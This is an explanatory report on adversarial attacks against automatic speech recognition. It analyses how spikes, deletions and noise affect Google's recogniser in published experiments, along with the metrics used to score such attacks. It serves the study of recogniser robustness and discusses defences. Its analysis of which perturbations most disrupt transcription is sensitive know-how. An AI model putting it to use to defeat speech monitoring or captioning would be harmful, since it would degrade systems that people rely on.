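# How Much of a Speech Recording Must Be Altered to Make Speech Recognition Fail

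## How does a recogniser read audio, and what does "fraction perturbed" measure?

Automatic speech recognition systems, or recognisers, convert recorded speech into text. Dictation, captioning, voice assistants and the automated monitoring of phone calls depend on them. Recognisers work well on clear speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), puts the error on English audiobooks at around 2% of words. But small, deliberate changes to a very short part of a recording can make the text wrong. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, report errors in 10% of trials after placing spikes in 1% of one speech sound, and in 43% after replacing the whole sound. The meaning of these percentages depends on what the recogniser computes from the audio, what the 1% is a share of, and how the researchers counted errors.

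### From sound wave to text

Sound reaches a microphone as changing air pressure. The recording equipment measures that pressure at regular intervals and stores each measurement, called a sample, as a whole number. A companion chapter, *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, gives 16,000 samples a second as a common rate for microphone speech and 8,000 as sufficient for telephone speech. Microphone samples are usually 16-bit numbers, from −32,768 to 32,767. At 16,000 samples a second, a three-second sentence becomes a list of 48,000 numbers.

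Many recognisers first cut that list into frames, short slices that are typically 25 ms long (400 samples) and start every 10 ms (160 samples). Three seconds of speech therefore yield about 300 overlapping frames, and each sample falls in two or three of them. The software usually multiplies every frame by a curve that tapers towards the edges. A common curve, the Hamming window, keeps only 8% of the amplitude at the edge, so a change in the middle of a frame affects that frame far more than the same change at its end.

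A discrete Fourier transform (DFT) then converts the samples of each frame into the strengths of its component frequencies. Each strength is calculated from all the samples in the frame, so changing one sample can disturb the whole range of frequencies. Next, a bank of filters adds up the energy in bands spaced along the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch given by mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The lowest 1,000 Hz cover 1,000 mels, while 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138, so the features are most detailed at the low frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of each band's energy to produce the log-mel features. Doubling the energy then raises these values by the same amount in a quiet frame as in a loud one, while adding a fixed amount of energy changes the values of a quiet frame more.

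Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, works this way. It takes 3,000 frames for 30 seconds of audio, with 80 mel bands in earlier versions and 128 in later ones, according to *DiCoW* (2025). The version of the DeepSpeech recogniser that Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked in *Audio Adversarial Examples* uses 50 frames a second, and some newer models instead learn their own features from the raw samples.

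Decoding, the step from features to text, commonly takes one of two forms. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network outputs a letter or a blank for every time step, and the software merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so that "d-i-i-blank-n-n-blank-n-e-r-r" becomes "dinner". An attention decoder produces the text piece by piece, computing each piece from the encoded audio of the whole recording and the text produced so far. Jurafsky and Martin point out that CTC treats the output at each step as independent of the others, given the audio, and so needs a separate language model (a model of which words tend to follow which). An attention decoder learns one from its training transcripts. In either case, knowledge of likely word sequences may restore a word whose sound is damaged, or may cause one wrong word to lead to another.

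### Perturbations and attackers

A perturbation is any change to the audio meant to cause a wrong transcription. If x is the list of samples and δ the list of changes, the recogniser receives x + δ. A simple perturbation follows a fixed rule, such as inserting spikes, adding noise or deleting a stretch. For an optimised perturbation, the attacker searches for the changes that do the most harm, often using gradients, which measure how the recogniser's output responds to a slight change in each sample.

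Attacks can also be untargeted, aiming for any wrong text, or targeted, aiming for one particular text. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, defines an untargeted attack as one that chooses the perturbation to maximise the mismatch between the recogniser's output and the correct text, and a targeted attack as one that minimises the mismatch between the output and the attacker's chosen text. The survey adds that a person should be unable to tell the altered recording from the original, a condition that many simple perturbations do not meet.

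*TransferBreaker* (2026) explains that targeted attacks are harder because they must produce a specific and often lengthy output. Researchers disagree about whether untargeted attacks are worth studying. Carlini and Wagner say untargeted attacks on speech are usually uninteresting, since changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" does little for an attacker. Abdullah and colleagues consider a dissident whose calls a government transcribes and searches for keywords, and who needs only a sufficiently wrong transcript. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to success rates that are not directly comparable.

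A white-box attacker knows the recogniser's structure and internal parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most its output. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) uses an intermediate setup, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a public stand-in model with full access to it and never queries the real target. An attacker can also compute a new perturbation for each recording or reuse one for all of them. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) reuses one, which saves computation but makes the attack somewhat less effective on each recording.

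### A percentage of what?

Phonemes are the basic speech sounds of a language, such as the vowel in "beet". Abdullah and colleagues count 44 in English and report an average phoneme length of 31 ms in their data. At 16,000 samples a second, that is 496 samples, so 1% of a phoneme is about five samples. The table shows those five samples and the whole phoneme in relation to a three-second sentence.

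| Change | Samples altered | Share of the phoneme | Share of the recording | Frames touched, of about 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five adjacent samples | 5 | 1% | 0.01% | 2 or 3 (about 1%) |
| Five samples spread from one end of the phoneme to the other | 5 | 1% | 0.01% | 5 or 6 (about 2%) |
| The whole phoneme | 496 | 100% | 1% | 5 or 6 (about 2%) |

The same five samples can thus be 1% or 0.01% of the audio, and can affect up to 2% of the frames. Five scattered samples reach as many frames as replacing the entire phoneme, but the two alterations change the content of each frame by different amounts.

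The figure of 31 ms may be too low. Abdullah and colleagues attacked 7,600 phonemes in 240 recorded sentences, or about 32 per sentence, and 32 phonemes of 31 ms would fill only one second. But one of their test sentences, "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", has eleven words. Jurafsky and Martin put the average word in conversation at about 250 ms, so the sentence would last nearly three seconds. In an example from *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a speaker makes thirteen sounds in 1.059 seconds, or 81 ms each. An 81 ms phoneme has about 1,300 samples; 1% of it is 13 samples, and the whole phoneme is 2.7% of a three-second sentence. The number of samples also depends on the sampling rate, and a 31 ms phoneme in telephone audio has only 248.

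The fraction sometimes refers to coefficients rather than samples. In their main attack on single phonemes, Abdullah and colleagues discard half of the coefficients in a 31 ms window, which in the DFT version of the attack means half of the frequency components. When the software converts the rest back into a sound wave, almost every sample in the window has a new value.

The number of samples changed is called L0 in this literature, but most researchers limit the size of the changes instead. L-infinity is the largest change to any one sample, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose one perturbation consists of five spikes, each of which shifts one sample by 20,000, and another is a faint hiss that shifts all 48,000 samples by 200. The hiss is 9,600 times larger than the spikes by L0, the spikes are 100 times larger by L-infinity, and the two are nearly equal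 by L2, at about 44,700 for the spikes and 43,800 for the hiss.

In papers on speech attacks, "small" often means quiet rather than brief. Neekhara and colleagues capped L-infinity at values between 100 and 400 but allowed every sample to change, and Carlini and Wagner also optimised over the whole recording. Their results therefore don't directly show how few samples an attacker needs to change.

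### What counts as a failure

Suppose a speaker says "the boy put the red cup on the old table" and an attack makes the recogniser return "cap" for "cup". Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the scoring.

If any wrong word counts, this is a complete success. Abdullah and colleagues score evasion in this way, and the share of sentences with at least one wrong word is known as the sentence error rate. The more usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which Jurafsky and Martin define as follows:

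WER = 100 × (insertions + substitutions + deletions) / (words in the correct transcript)

One substitution in ten words gives a WER of 10%. In an example from a phone conversation, six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against thirteen spoken words give 76.9%. Because inserted words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

The character error rate (CER) applies the same idea to characters and is common for Chinese. In the "cup" example, one character in forty is wrong, so the CER is 2.5%. This attack fails under the rule used by Neekhara and colleagues, who report success only when the CER exceeds 0.5 (50%) because they think a reader should be unable to recover the original from the transcript. It also fails under Carlini and Wagner's rule for targeted attacks, which allows no misspellings or extra characters, unless the attacker wanted exactly this sentence with "cap"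 in it.

Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in two transcripts, regardless of word order. It treats the word counts as two vectors and divides their dot product by the product of their lengths, so identical counts give 1 and transcripts with no word in common give 0. Our example scores 0.94. Abdullah and colleagues read a value of 0.5 as half the sentence being wrong, which is only a rough guide. If the recogniser had kept the three instances of "the" and replaced the seven other words with new ones, the similarity would still be 0.56, although the WER would be 70%.

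Differences in formatting can also count as errors, even though nobody would hear them. Researchers usually standardise spellings, contractions and numbers before scoring, so that "$100" and "one hundred dollars" match. Skipping this step distorts the results most when a single differing word is enough to count a trial as a success.

Recognisers also make mistakes on unaltered audio, so a fair estimate of an attack's effect must exclude those mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin list word error rates of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for phone calls between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Error rates are higher when scored by sentence, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence wrong. If errors were independent, a word error rate of 5% would leave at least one error in about 40% of ten-word sentences. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true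 share would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest correction is to score the recogniser's transcripts of the clean recordings by the same rule and subtract that failure rate. If 10% of the perturbed recordings fail and 4% of the clean ones do, the perturbation accounts for six percentage points. Abdullah and colleagues state no clean error rate for their spike test, which makes the lower of its two results harder to interpret. Neekhara and colleagues instead compare the transcript of the perturbed audio with the recogniser's own transcript of the clean audio. This sets the baseline to zero, but a perturbation that corrects a mistake also counts as an error.

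### How much damage can a listener hear?

An attack that also ruins the recording for human listeners is of little use to most attackers, so studies also report some measure of quality. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) computes it in decibels as 20 log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 size defined above. A higher value means a weaker perturbation.

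For local changes, the SNR depends heavily on the stretch of audio over which it is computed, so a recording with a respectable overall SNR can still contain a loud click. Adding either the five spikes or the hiss from the earlier example to speech with a steady root-mean-square amplitude of 2,000 gives an SNR of about 20 dB over the full three seconds. Over the 31 ms phoneme that contains the spikes, the SNR is still about 20 dB for the hiss but about 0 dB for the spikes, which means the spikes carry about as much energy as the speech sound itself.

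Carlini and Wagner use a different decibel figure, the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech. It is negative for quiet perturbations and does not depend on how long the perturbation lasts. Changing a single sample from near zero to the loudest value in the recording gives about 0 dB.

Neither figure models human hearing. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a standard automatic score for telephone audio that accounts for noise, jitter and lost packets. Abdullah and colleagues describe it as running from 1 (bad) to 5 (high). They regard it as a substitute for listener studies, although for their main attack they also asked people to transcribe a phone call, and 61 completed the task. PESQ gives one score for a whole recording and does not show where the damage is, so it probably suits noise spread over a call better than a click a few samples long.

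## What happens when spikes replace part of a phoneme?

Abdullah and colleagues describe the spike experiment in less than a page of an appendix to a paper about a more elaborate attack. They ran it as a quick check on how sensitive a commercial recogniser is to artificial changes. They reasoned that a sound unlike anything in a recogniser's training recordings might confuse it. A sudden jump to the loudest value in the file is about the simplest such sound. They did not expect much effect, because popular recognisers train on degraded as well as clean audio, and a model that generalises well should cope with such a simple change.

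### The experiment

The recordings came from TIMIT, a standard collection of read English. According to *Learning Latent Representations for Speech Generation and Transformation* (2017), TIMIT has 6,300 recordings, ten from each of 630 speakers, totaling 5.4 hours. It also has hand-made timestamps for every phoneme, so Abdullah and colleagues could alter one phoneme and leave the rest of the sentence untouched.

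The researchers worked through a word one phoneme at a time. For each phoneme, they set every sample to the largest amplitude in the whole recording and sent the file to Google's speech recognition service. They then repeated this, replacing only 1% of the phoneme's samples. Google offered a "Normal" model for clean speech, such as requests to a home assistant, and a "Phone" model for calls. For brevity, the researchers tested the spikes on only the Normal model.

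Replacing 1% of a phoneme's samples with spikes made Google's model produce an incorrect transcript in 10% of trials, and replacing all of them did so in only 43%. According to the paper, a recogniser may get a word right even when one of its phonemes is maximally perturbed, particularly if that phoneme is hardly sounded. The rest of the word and the sentence often provide enough information.

The 10% result is therefore better compared with 43% than with 100%. Overwriting the whole phoneme removes all the information in those samples, and it caused errors in only 43% of trials. Spikes in 1% of the samples caused about a quarter as many errors.

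The 2019 text was a preprint, and a revised version appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. The accepted manuscript of that version moves the experiment from Appendix B to Appendix D and adds a new test before it, in which random frames are deleted. The method, the choice of a single model and both percentages are unchanged, and the revision adds none of the details missing from the preprint.

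### How many samples is 1%?

The study's average phoneme length of 31 ms, which makes 1% of a phoneme about five samples, is lower than measurements of TIMIT. *Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) reports a mean of 79.4 ms across all segments in the training data, including silences. Vowels average 86.0 ms, even stops (brief sounds such as "b" and "t") average 39.3 ms, and no class of sound in that paper has a mean as low as 31 ms.

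The higher figure also fits the length of the recordings, which average 3.1 seconds. 32 phonemes of 79.4 ms would fill 2.5 seconds, leaving a plausible 0.6 seconds or so for pauses.

In the 1% condition, spikes therefore probably replaced about 13 samples per phoneme on average, with roughly 6 in a typical stop, 14 in a typical vowel and 16 in a strong fricative such as "s". In phonemes shorter than 6.25 ms, 1% is less than one sample, and the authors do not explain how they rounded.

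### Missing details

Abdullah and colleagues do not say where in the phoneme the altered 1% was. It could have been a single run of neighbouring samples or many isolated ones, and these affect the features a recogniser computes quite differently.

The authors also don't report how many phonemes they tested with spikes. Their main attack covered 7,600 phonemes in 240 recordings, but for the spikes they mention only the TIMIT corpus. If they tested all 7,600, the random error would be about one percentage point in either direction. If they tested only 100, the number of recordings in their separate white noise test, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 4% to 16% for the 10% result and 33% to 53% for the 43% result. Phonemes from the same sentence are not independent trials, so the true intervals are wider. Even so, chance is unlikely to account for the difference between the two results.

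The missing clean error rate could matter more. If any wrong word in the sentence counted as a success, a sentence that Google's model got wrong without any spikes would count as a success for each of its 32 or so phonemes. Mistakes in 24 of the 240 clean sentences would then produce a success rate of 10% even if the spikes had no effect. That many mistakes is plausible, since even a low word error rate means that a much larger share of sentences contain an error.

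The authors may well have avoided this problem. For their main attack, they compare the transcripts of the altered and original audio, which removes most of the clean errors from the count. But they do not say whether they did the same for the spikes, or whether they scored the affected word or the whole sentence.

### What two points can show

A hundredfold increase in the number of altered samples raised the success rate 4.3-fold. If the success rates include clean errors, which the recognizer makes even without spikes, the real increase was larger. With a clean error rate of 5%, for example, the spikes would account for 5 percentage points of the lower success rate and 38 of the higher one, a 7.6-fold increase. In either case, the success rate grew much more slowly than the number of altered samples.

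The shape of the curve between the two points is unknown. The authors did not test phonemes in which 10% of the samples were spikes, and estimates of the success rate in that case depend on the shape assumed. A straight line through their two results gives 13%. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in spikes multiplies the success rate by the same factor, gives 21%. If each tenfold increase instead adds the same number of percentage points, the estimate is about 27%. If the effect levels off early, the rate could already be close to 43%.

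The straight line is probably the least plausible of these, unless the clean error rate was high. At zero altered samples, it still gives a success rate of 9.7%, so almost all of the lower result would be errors that occur without any alteration. If the clean error rate was low, the curve must rise steeply over the first few samples and flatten later. One more measurement, at 0.1% or 10% of the phoneme, would have narrowed the possibilities considerably.

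The two percentages also come from testing one model at one time. The paper's main attack affected different recognisers to very different degrees, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages from another system.

### What a spike adds to a vowel

Abdullah and colleagues did not analyse the altered signal, and they treated Google's model as a black box. The calculations below are this report's own and apply the usual log-mel steps to an invented example. They indicate what a recogniser that uses log-mel features would receive as input, but do not predict its transcript.

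The example is a steady vowel with a root-mean-square amplitude of 2,000, in a recording whose largest sample is 10,000. Assume that 80% of the vowel's energy lies below 1 kHz, 19.9% between 1 and 5 kHz, and 0.1% above 5 kHz. The last share is small because vowels usually extend no higher than 5 kHz, according to *Impulse Noise Removal in Speech Using Wavelets* (Nongpiur, 2013). Each frame has 400 samples and a Hamming window, whose squared values add up to about 159.

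The energy of the vowel in one frame is then

2,000² × 159 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁸

and a single spike in the middle of the frame, where the window has a value of 1, has an energy of

10,000² = 1.0 × 10⁸

One sample out of 400 therefore carries about 16% as much energy as the entire vowel frame.

The spike's energy also has a different distribution over the frequencies. If a frame contains nothing but one sample of height A at position m, component k of its Fourier transform is

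X(k) = A · w(m) · exp(−2πikm/400)

where w(m) is the value of the window at that position. The exponential changes only the phase, so the magnitude is A · w(m) at every frequency. In other words, the spectrum is flat. Nongpiur likewise describes impulse noise as a short burst of energy with a wide bandwidth, and gives typing, the click of a car's indicator and raindrops on a windscreen as everyday examples.

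The table shows how this flat spectrum combines with the vowel. The last three rows give the average rise in the frame's energy.

| | Below 1 kHz | 1 to 5 kHz | 5 to 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mel scale up to 8 kHz | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Share of the vowel's energy (assumed) | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Share of one spike's energy | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Rise from one spike | 0.1 dB | 1.4 dB | 17.8 dB |
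| Rise from five adjacent spikes | 1.9 dB | 4.1 dB | 15.1 dB |
| Rise from five spikes spread evenly over 31 ms | 0.1 dB | 1.8 dB | 18.8 dB |

On average over wide frequency ranges, a single spike hardly changes the energy at low frequencies, where the vowel is strong, but it multiplies the energy above 5 kHz by about 60. In a narrow band below 1 kHz, the spike may add to the vowel or partly cancel it, depending on their phases, which could raise or lower the energy by up to about 1.5 dB.

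The mel scale limits a spike's effect. The range above 5 kHz makes up more than a third of the frequencies but only about a sixth of the mel bands, so most of a recogniser's features come from the part of the spectrum that one spike barely changes. Some systems discard the upper range. Abdullah and colleagues describe low-pass filtering as a normal part of preprocessing, since most of the energy in speech lies between 300 and 3,000 Hz. A recogniser that removed everything above 4 kHz would lose the clearest trace of the spike. This could be one reason why nine out of ten trials in the 1% condition failed, but the experiment can't test this.

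The assumed amplitudes matter a great deal. The researchers set the spikes to the loudest value in each recording, so a spike stands out less in the loudest vowel of a sentence than in a faint consonant. If the sound in the frame has a root-mean-square amplitude of 200 instead of 2,000, the same spike has about 16 times the energy of the whole frame. Nongpiur, writing about click removal, notes that a vowel usually masks the low-frequency part of an impulse, but in a consonant or a pause that part remains audible as a thud.

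### Adjacent and scattered spikes

Every spike strongly affects one or two frames, wherever it falls. The Hamming window weakens a spike near the edge of a frame, but frames start every 160 samples, so every sample is within 80 samples of the middle of a frame. Within that distance, the window keeps at least 68% of the amplitude. A spike in the middle of one frame raises the level above 5 kHz by 17.8 dB in that frame and by about 4 dB in each of the two neighbouring frames. A spike halfway between the middles of two frames raises that level by 14.5 dB in both.

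Five adjacent spikes fall in hardly any more frames than one spike does, but they form a wider pulse, 0.3 ms long, which has a larger share of its energy at low frequencies. Below 1 kHz, the five spikes reinforce one another and have about 23 times the energy of a single spike. At higher frequencies they partly cancel, and at 3,200 and 6,400 Hz they cancel completely. Above 5 kHz, they have only about half the energy of a single spike.

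The run of five spikes is therefore more likely to disturb the frequencies that identify a vowel. It raises the level between 1 and 5 kHz by about 4 dB, compared with 1.4 dB for one spike, but only in one or two frames. A recogniser may compensate by using the undamaged frames on either side.

If the five spikes are evenly spaced from one end of a 31 ms phoneme to the other, they reach all five or six of its frames. In four or five of those frames, they raise the level of frequencies above 5 kHz by more than 10 dB. Each frame still contains nearly all of the original vowel, and the spectrum below 1 kHz is almost unchanged.

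The two arrangements alter equal numbers of samples by equal amounts, so they have about the same L0, L2 and SNR. One briefly damages a broad part of the spectrum, and the other adds high-frequency sound throughout the phoneme. Which causes more errors depends on the recogniser, and the 10% result could refer to either arrangement.

The contrast is sharper for a phoneme of more typical length, 79 ms. A run of 13 adjacent spikes has twice the energy of the vowel in its frame, mostly at low frequencies. If the 13 spikes are spread out, they reach all 10 or 11 frames that overlap the phoneme.

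### When every sample has the same value

Replacing the whole phoneme produces a different kind of signal from replacing 1% of it. If every sample has the value 10,000, the spikes merge into a constant signal, which has no energy at any frequency except zero. The Hamming window spreads this energy up to about 80 Hz, which affects only the lowest few mel bands. In a 79 ms phoneme, five or six consecutive frames lie entirely within the constant signal, and none of them contains the resonances that identify a vowel.

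SNR is misleading for this change. A constant offset is silent, so a listener would hear a gap, with a click at either end where the signal jumps to the plateau and back. But the plateau has 25 times the energy of the vowel it replaces, so the SNR over the phoneme is about −14 dB, which would normally mean that a very loud noise had drowned out the speech.

Many recognisers start with a filter called pre-emphasis, which strengthens high frequencies relative to low ones, and this filter removes most of the plateau. *Memo2496* (2025), a paper on emotion in music, gives the usual formula:

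x′(n) = x(n) − 0.97 x(n−1)

Within the plateau, each new value is 10,000 − 9,700 = 300. At the plateau's first sample, the previous value comes from ordinary speech and is perhaps close to zero, so the new value is about 10,000. Just after its last sample, the new value is about −9,700. A phoneme with several hundred altered samples has become two isolated spikes with near silence between them.

Not all recognisers use this pre-emphasis filter. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes Whisper's feature extraction as going straight from the sound wave to windowed frames. Without pre-emphasis, energy surges in the lowest mel bands, and each edge of the plateau has a broad spectrum that weakens towards the high frequencies. An edge has about 2.6 times the amplitude of a single spike of the same height at 1 kHz, and half the spike's amplitude at 8 kHz. Nongpiur counts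 a sudden shift in a signal's average level as a form of impulse, and both edges fit this description.

Overwriting the phoneme, with or without the filter, is close to muting it and adding two clicks. The 43% result therefore mostly reflects how often Google's model made errors when one phoneme was missing, while the 10% result reflects how often a few clicks caused errors with about 99% of the phoneme's samples still in place. Because errors arise in different ways in the two conditions, drawing a single curve through both results is questionable.

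The success rate might not rise steadily from one condition to the other. If a random half of the phoneme's samples were set to 10,000 and the other half kept their original values, the jumps between them would add noise with about six times the power of the vowel, spread evenly up to 8 kHz. This noise could well mislead a recogniser more often than a plateau does, despite altering only half as many samples. If so, the highest success rate would lie between the two conditions that Abdullah and colleagues tested.

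The analysis above takes their description literally. They write in one place that they replaced each sample with the largest amplitude value, and in another that they increased the amplitude of the samples to the maximum. If they kept the sign of each sample, so that negative values became −10,000, the result would be a harsh, square-edged wave rather than a plateau. The wave would cross zero at the same moments as the original vowel and preserve some of its frequency pattern. The first wording is more specific and favours the plateau, but the question can't be settled without the code or the audio.

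### Could an attacker use spikes?

The authors could easily pick out the spikes in the altered recordings, which reminded them of the distortion and jitter on phone calls. They do not say how many people listened, and they give no PESQ score for the spikes, although they used PESQ to judge the white noise. The vowel example makes their impression plausible. Nongpiur considers a click inaudible at most sound levels only if it rises less than 0.2 dB above the speech, and a single spike in the example exceeds the vowel's own energy above 5 kHz by almost 18 dB.

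Because the spikes sound like a bad phone line, someone who hears the clicks may blame the connection and not suspect an attack. But recognisers for phone calls train on audio with this kind of damage, so spikes may be too familiar to them for the attack to work. Google's Phone model, trained on call audio, withstood the study's main attack better than the Normal model did. The study did not test whether the same is true for spikes.

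Abdullah and colleagues also predict that spikes would probably fail against a recogniser with adversarial training, in which developers add altered recordings with correct transcripts to the training data. They call this defence trivial to implement and argue that a model should distinguish spikes about as well as people can, but they did not test this by training a recogniser on spikes. They did try adversarial training against their main attack, which removes weak frequency components, and it made small keyword recognisers less accurate on clean speech.

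Spikes are probably easier to defend against. They follow the same rule in every recording and are not tailored to a particular model's weaknesses, so a recogniser could learn to ignore them from fairly few examples. Software could also remove many of them before recognition, since a jump to the maximum value within a single sample is rare in natural speech.

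## How do errors grow as more of the audio is damaged at random?

Unlike the two spike results, the deletion test in the revised paper by Abdullah and colleagues shows how errors build up between light and heavy damage, though for a different kind of damage. They deleted randomly chosen pieces of a recording, varied the total share deleted and the length of each piece, and measured the error rate for all sixteen combinations.

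### Deleting pieces of a word

The test ran Google's speech recognition service on 100 files, each containing one spoken word. Abdullah and colleagues call the deleted pieces "frames", but these are not the overlapping frames from which a recogniser computes its features. Each table cell gives the percentage of words the service got wrong, followed by the PESQ score.

| Length of each deleted piece | 20% of audio deleted | 25% deleted | 30% deleted | 35% deleted |
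|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 26% (2.6) | 33% (2.3) | 34% (2.3) | 55% (1.9) |
| 25 ms | 26% (2.5) | 39% (2.2) | 48% (2.0) | 58% (1.9) |
| 30 ms | 30% (2.4) | 43% (2.0) | 52% (2.0) | 67% (1.7) |
| 35 ms | 33% (2.2) | 49% (2.0) | 57% (1.9) | 71% (1.7) |

With 100 files, each percentage has a random error of about nine points in either direction. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single cell, because the error rate rises in 23 of the 24 steps from one cell to its neighbour on the right or below and stays the same in the other.

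The share of audio deleted and the length of the deleted pieces both increase by a factor of 1.75 across the table, so their effects can be compared fairly. As the share grows, the error rate averaged over the four lengths rises 34 percentage points, from 29% to 63%. As the pieces get longer, the error rate averaged over the four shares rises about 16 points, from 37% to about 53%. Within these ranges, increasing the share therefore raises the error rate roughly twice as much as lengthening the pieces.

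Deleting a larger share also makes the holes longer, because randomly chosen pieces sometimes lie next to each other and merge. If each piece is chosen independently, the average hole is 1/(1 − p) pieces long, where p is the share deleted, which gives 1.25 pieces at 20% and 1.54 at 35%. But merging can't explain the whole effect of the share. Deleting 35% in 20 ms pieces produces 55% errors with holes averaging 31 ms, while deleting 20% in 35 ms pieces produces only 33% errors, even though the holes average 44 ms.

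The number of deleted pieces is a poor predictor of the error rate. In a 700 ms file, every cell on the diagonal from top left to bottom right represents seven deleted pieces. The error rates along that diagonal are 26%, 39%, 52% and 71%, so lengthening each piece by 15 ms nearly triples the error rate.

The error rate also seems to rise faster as more audio is deleted. A straight line through the averages for the four shares would reach zero errors at about 7% deleted. Since the true rate can't fall below the recogniser's error rate on clean words, the curve is probably flatter below 20% than above it. The curve for spikes seemed to have the opposite shape, with a steep rise over the first few samples. One plausible reason is that a spike adds a foreign sound, however few samples it occupies, while a very short deletion removes little that the neighbouring audio doesn't also contain.

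Abdullah and colleagues again give no error rate for the unaltered files. If Google's service got 15 of the 100 unaltered words wrong, deletion would account for 11 percentage points of the lowest error rate and 56 of the highest, a fivefold increase instead of the 2.7-fold increase in the raw figures. They also don't say whether they replaced the deleted audio with silence or joined the remaining pieces. Joining the pieces would shorten a word by 35% in the last column, so the recogniser would have to process faster speech as well as missing speech.

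### Adding white noise to every sample

In a related test, Abdullah and colleagues added white noise, a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies, to 100 single-word files. Google's service got 35% of the words wrong. The average PESQ score was 1.06, close to the bottom of the scale.

Deleting a quarter of the audio in 20 ms pieces caused about as many errors, 33%, at a PESQ of 2.3. The hiss and deletion tests therefore reached similar error rates with very different fractions of the samples altered and very different sound quality, so PESQ does not reliably predict errors across the two kinds of damage. Within the deletion test, it predicts them fairly well. The four combinations with a score of 2.0 have error rates between 43% and 52%, the three with a score of 1.9 between 55% and 58%, and the two with a score of 1.7 between 67% and 71%.

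Abdullah and colleagues conclude that trivial attacks of this sort have little success and ruin the audio for people. For white noise, they base this on a single result and don't state the noise level. Louder noise would presumably have caused more errors.

Noise need not cover every sample. Suppose that software adds random noise to each sample with probability p and leaves the others alone. If the noise values are independent of one another, the average spectrum is still flat, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

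SNR = 10 log₁₀(S² / (p · N²))

where S is the root-mean-square amplitude of the speech and N that of the noise on the altered samples. With noise as strong as the speech, altering every sample gives 0 dB, altering 10% gives 10 dB and altering 1% gives 20 dB. In terms of average energy, p works like a volume control.

Scattered noise also affects most frames even when it alters very few samples. If a fraction p of samples is altered, a 400-sample frame has no altered samples with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. About a third of frames therefore contain at least one altered sample when p is 0.1%, and about 98% do when p is 1%. In contrast, a single deletion covering 1% of a three-second sentence affects only five or six of its 300 frames. Error curves plotted against the fraction of samples altered would therefore not be directly comparable between the two methods.

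### Speech switched on and off

Research on interrupted speech began with human listeners. In *The intelligibility of interrupted speech*, Miller and Licklider (1950) switched speech on and off and found that how well people understood it depended on both the share of speech left and the rate of switching. *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) reports that people understand speech well when the gaps last between about 10 and 100 ms, even though a substantial fraction of the signal is missing.

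Adolfi and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with neural recognisers of several designs. They cut recordings into windows of equal length, replaced half the windows with silence or covered them with noise, and measured the word error rate for many window lengths. They compared the shapes of the resulting curves with those Miller and Licklider had published for human listeners.

Human understanding is moderately poor with the longest gaps, recovers almost completely at intermediate lengths, falls to its lowest point at moderately short ones and improves slightly at the shortest. Some recognisers followed a similar course. Under noise, others did worst somewhere between 1,000 and 100 ms and best at about 50 ms and below. The closest match to people was a transformer (a network built around attention) that takes the raw sound wave as input and was first trained on speech without transcripts,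 though its error rates still differed from theirs.

The fraction of audio damaged predicts little on its own. Half of the audio was missing or masked at every point on these curves, yet performance ranged from poor to nearly normal.

### Why many short gaps do less harm

Suppose software cuts a recording into equal pieces and silences a random half of them. The table shows how often a word or phoneme would survive or disappear, assuming a word lasts 250 ms and a phoneme 80 ms, roughly the averages given earlier.

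| Length of each piece | Words left untouched | Words lost entirely | Phonemes lost entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 44% | 44% | 48% |
| 250 ms | 25% | 25% | 42% |
| 125 ms | 13% | 13% | 34% |
| 50 ms | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 20 ms | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |

When the damaged pieces are one second long, most words are either intact or missing, and a recogniser can transcribe the intact ones but has to guess the missing ones. When the pieces are 20 ms long, almost every word is damaged, but 97% of phonemes survive at least in part. A recogniser can often identify words from these fragments because speech changes slowly enough that part of a vowel resembles the rest of it.

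When the damaged pieces are 125 to 250 ms long, most words lose something, often whole phonemes. This could be why some recognisers did worse at these lengths than with one-second gaps, which leave many words undamaged.

Deleting speech at regular intervals does less damage than deleting it at random, because regular gaps never merge. If speech alternates between 50 ms on and 50 ms off, an 80 ms phoneme always keeps at least 30 ms. Deleting half of the 50 ms pieces at random removes 18% of such phonemes entirely.

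The same reasoning may also explain why errors accelerated in the deletion test. When the deleted pieces are short, a whole phoneme is lost only if several adjacent pieces are deleted, and the chance of that rises much faster than the share of audio deleted. For a 40 ms sound, about the length of a typical stop such as "b" or "t", the chance of losing all of it rises from 0.8% in the mildest condition in the table to about 11% in the most severe. A short isolated word contains few other clues to its identity if its first consonant is lost.

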